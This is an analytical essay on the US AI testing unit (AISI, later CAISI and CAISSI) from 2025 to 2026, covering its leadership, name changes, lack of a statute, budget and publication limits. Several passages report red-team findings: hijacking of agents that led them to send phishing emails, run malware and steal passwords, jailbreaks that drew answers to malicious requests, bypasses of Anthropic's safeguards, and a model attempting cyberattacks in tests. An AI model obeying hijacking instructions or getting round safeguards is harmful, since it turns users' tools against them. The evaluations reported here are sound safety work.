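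Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides better evidence that testing before release continued. Both institutes examined several versions of the system Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, including versions used on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before those models were deployed. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, before the renaming, and Opus 4.1 in August, after it. The testers found several ways around the safeguards, one of which led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards rather than fix a single flaw.

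Both companies had reasons to flatter a government partner, but they also admitted faults in their own products, which makes their accounts more credible. Neither said how much time CAISI had spent on its tests before and after June, so the posts show that the work continued but not whether its scale stayed the same.

In May 2026, NIST said that the unit had renegotiated its earlier testing partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. At the same time, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that again covered testing before release.

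### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's most visible new work was on Chinese AI. On September 30, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini also cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

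The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software, by giving them malicious instructions to divert them from the user's request. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on frontier American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

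In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* examined a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released the month before. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models. The model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

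Lutnick said the September results showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores that CAISI published in December support this for cyber tasks but not on every benchmark. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best American score was 90.2% and DeepSeek's was 89%. DeepSeek V3.1 also beat gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on six of the eight benchmarks, and Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score on one mathematics test. CAISI's staff published results that did not fully support their secretary's claim, which is some evidence of their independence.

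These evaluations carried out the new functions in the June statement, but they used familiar methods. Under Kelly, the institute had already tested whether models would assist with malicious requests. The difference was in which results the government made public. Under its old name, the institute had published the results of a pre-release test of an American model, conducted jointly with its UK counterpart. In the second half of 2025, CAISI published evaluations of Chinese models, with American ones for comparison, while details of flaws in American products came from their makers. Officials may have learned as much about those products as before, but the public depended more on what the companies chose to disclose.

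## Whether the departures, the new administration or the legal basis mattered most

There are three main explanations for what happened to the institute in 2025. The departures may have left it with nobody senior enough to defend it. The Trump administration may have been bound to remake it, whoever was in charge. Or it may have been easy to remake because it had very little money and Congress had never established it by law. All three could be partly true, but each implies a different order of events and a different outcome once the government began to fill the vacant posts in 2026.

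### Whether a director could have protected it

The timing of the institute's troubles in the first weeks of 2025 suggests that the departures were not decisive. Trump revoked Biden's executive order while Kelly was still director. News that the institute's staff would miss the Paris summit came two days after she announced her exit, which left little time for her absence to have caused it.

The threatened layoffs are a better test of how much the departures mattered, because they came when the institute had no publicly named director. It should have been most vulnerable then, but it escaped the cuts after Republican senators and technology companies objected. Its most effective defenders were outside the institute, so it still had their support after Kelly left.

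A director might still have influenced the details of the June 2025 change. The planned new name reportedly included "Safety" until a few days before the announcement, so someone Lutnick trusted might have persuaded him to keep it, though there is no public evidence that anyone tried.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he held the job for only four days. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, who said that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the administration over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for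 mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

A Commerce Department official gave The Daily Signal a different account, saying the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

These accounts overlap, since someone in his first week could still be completing that process, but they differ on who made the decision and why. The Post's version better explains the quick reversal. MeriTalk noted that Burns's LinkedIn profile showed he had been at Anthropic since December 2024, so the department presumably knew about the job when it chose him. An objection from the White House is therefore a more likely cause than second thoughts at the department, which gave no reason of its own.

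His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had called him "the next Director" without saying the job was temporary. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that the department gave no reason for his departure.

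Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, suggested in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. There is little evidence for this, and Khanna wrote elsewhere in the letter that Fall had resigned.

By then NIST had a confirmed director, Raman, after 18 months without one. NIST (2026) announced him as its 18th director on July 6, and two weeks later he also became CAISI's acting director. The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent CAISI director within weeks, but CAISI still had none in early November.

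The unit went through major changes under each of these arrangements.

| Date | What changed | Head of the unit | Head of NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revoked the order behind much of its work | Elizabeth Kelly | An acting director |
| June 2025 | Lutnick gave it a new name and new functions | Nobody publicly named | An acting director |
| April 2026 | The White House reportedly removed its new director | Collin Burns | An acting director |
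| June 2026 | The White House reportedly stopped it from publishing test results | Chris Fall | An acting director |
| Autumn 2026 | It took its current name, and the White House reportedly planned to move three of its senior officials | Arvind Raman (acting) | Arvind Raman |

The changes did not cluster in the periods without a leader, as they should have if a missing leader had been the main problem. Burns's removal fits that explanation especially poorly, because the administration itself caused the vacancy.

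Having a director did not give the unit much influence either. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article from the AI policy publication Transformer, described how the Commerce Department came to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Fall received a briefing on their capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested the technology days before it went offline. But the unit's findings appear to have made little difference to the decision, which came out of a struggle among people closer to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and his former AI adviser David Sacks.

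### What the change of president explains

If the new administration mattered most, the changes should have come soon after the inauguration and matched Trump's priorities. The events of early 2025 fit this explanation much better. The revocation of Biden's order, Vance's speech in Paris and the new consortium agreement all came by the end of March. It is hard to imagine a Democratic administration making the same changes.

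The unit's second name change shows presidential influence more clearly. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump prefers to use it for AI in general.

The date of the change is uncertain. Khanna still used the old name on August 13, and news reports were using the new one by October 12. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017 and used to be about "artificial intelligence", was last modified on September 30. That suggests the change happened in late September, though NIST could have edited the page for another reason.

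However, Trump's election doesn't explain everything. Britain had also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name, so that shift didn't require a new American president. The election also didn't determine how much of the institute's earlier work would survive. Trump's officials could have closed the institute, but they kept its security testing and its agreements with companies.

The change of administration also can't explain why the administration later reversed its own decisions, since Trump was president throughout. The Commerce Department chose Burns, and the White House reportedly removed him. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, but less than a year later the White House reportedly stopped it from publishing assessments. Disagreements between Trump's officials and the arrival of models with much stronger hacking abilities are better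 explanations for the events of 2026.

### A unit without its own law

The Commerce Department created the institute inside NIST, and Congress has never passed a law establishing it or its successors. As Transformer pointed out, no statute sets out the institute's duties, so Lutnick could change its name and functions in June 2025 without asking Congress.

In 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved by voice vote a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act that would have written the institute into law, but the bill went no further. If Congress had passed it that year, the institute would have had a legal basis before Trump took office. According to MeriTalk, two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the bill on February 26, 2026.

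Several House members have made similar proposals. Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) opens with a section on the center. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, covered the center in their discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Transformer reported that their draft would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would also license and oversee the private organizations that audit AI models. But the draft would override many state AI laws, which most Democrats thought went too far.

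Obernolte then introduced a separate bill for the center, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on June 18. The committee's text (U.S. Congress, 2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and would list the center's duties. The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should move elsewhere in the department or become its own agency.

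This bill has wide support but has stalled. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none on June 25. The American Institute of Physics's science legislation tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), showed no further action as of mid-November. If neither chamber acts before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

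### How little money it has

Congress provided up to $10 million for the unit in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, gave the same figure and said it was about one-eighth of the budget of the unit's British counterpart.

Transformer put the unit's funding at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that the unit is spreading over two years. By that estimate, the British institute had more than three times the staff and almost six times as much money, which implies a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

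The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to get more done. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British testers had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some too, because it shares results with developers in confidence. Still, its absence from the documents is notable because OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly credited its staff with finding flaws in 2025.

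Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Transformer attributed the lower figure to House rules, which kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

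### Whether a law would have protected it

The lack of a statute explains how officials could change the institute so easily, but not why they wanted to. The institute had no statute under Biden either, and his officials used the same flexibility to set it up quickly and expand it. The lack of a statute therefore can't explain why the change came after the election.

A law and a large budget would not necessarily have protected the AI Safety Institute. Congress created the CHIPS program by statute and gave it tens of billions of dollars, yet most of the employees NIST dismissed in March 2025 worked in its offices. The institute, which had neither advantage, escaped those dismissals. NIST has a much older basis in law, but its top post still became vacant.

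Political support mattered more in both cases. The president's backing can even make up for a missing statute. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that this new White House group has no statutory authority. But its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump has put in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. His involvement gives the group a much better chance of being heard than Fall had.

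A statute would have made the center harder to abolish and its official name and duties harder to change. It might also have made recruitment easier by offering staff some stability. But it probably wouldn't have saved "AI safety" as Biden's officials understood it, because an administration that disliked the idea could have kept the center open and changed its priorities. The change of president mattered most, and the lack of a statute made its effects quicker and larger. The departures mattered least, though they also hurt the unit.

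### The move toward the White House

The unit's legal position became more important in October 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

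According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the unit about six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the White House reportedly removed Burns. A letter from June gives this account some support. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who wanted the unit to keep publishing its research, addressed it to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied Lutnick.

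On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the unit, which officially remains part of NIST.

Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the unit's findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public's interest. Others think being closer to Trump could make the unit more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

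The second group has a point about prominence. CAISI's experts had little say over Mythos and Fable partly because they were far from the people making the decision. Access to a country's leader doesn't have to compromise testing. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and companies still publish vulnerabilities that the institute finds. The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the unit's budget and had not increased it by November.

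The critics have no public example of the White House altering a test result, but their worry is reasonable because the White House had reportedly already intervened in who ran the unit and what it could publish. The Associated Press called CAISI an "independent" division of the Commerce Department, but no law made it independent, and the commerce secretary could always direct its staff. The new arrangement gives similar influence to officials who are closer to the president.

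### Whether it stopped publishing

The Associated Press also wrote that the unit had "stopped publishing its research". The claim dates to June 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the unit on national security grounds. Transformer later wrote that the administration had stopped the unit from publishing model assessments.

Security was a plausible reason. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Senator Budd's letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the order told the Treasury Department and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Detailed public reports from CAISI could have undermined that secrecy.

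Budd supported the security agencies' role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as much as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

If the unit stopped work completely, it did not stop for long. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's report. In July the unit and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. An evaluation of GLM-5.3, released in August, followed. The unit has also published advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI.

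On November 24, about two weeks after the Associated Press article, the unit issued NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" usually means how much better someone can do a task, such as making a weapon, with a model than without it. The draft shows that the unit still publishes guidance on how to run tests, but not that it publishes the results.

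Khanna's complaint in August was narrower and more plausible. He wrote that the unit had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Its 2025 reports had included such findings, as the AI Action Plan had called for. He gave Lutnick until September 1 to explain.

The evidence therefore suggests a selective or temporary restriction. All three model evaluations that NIST has listed since the June report are of Chinese models. The unit has published no comparable assessment of a new American model in that time, even though American companies make the most capable models.
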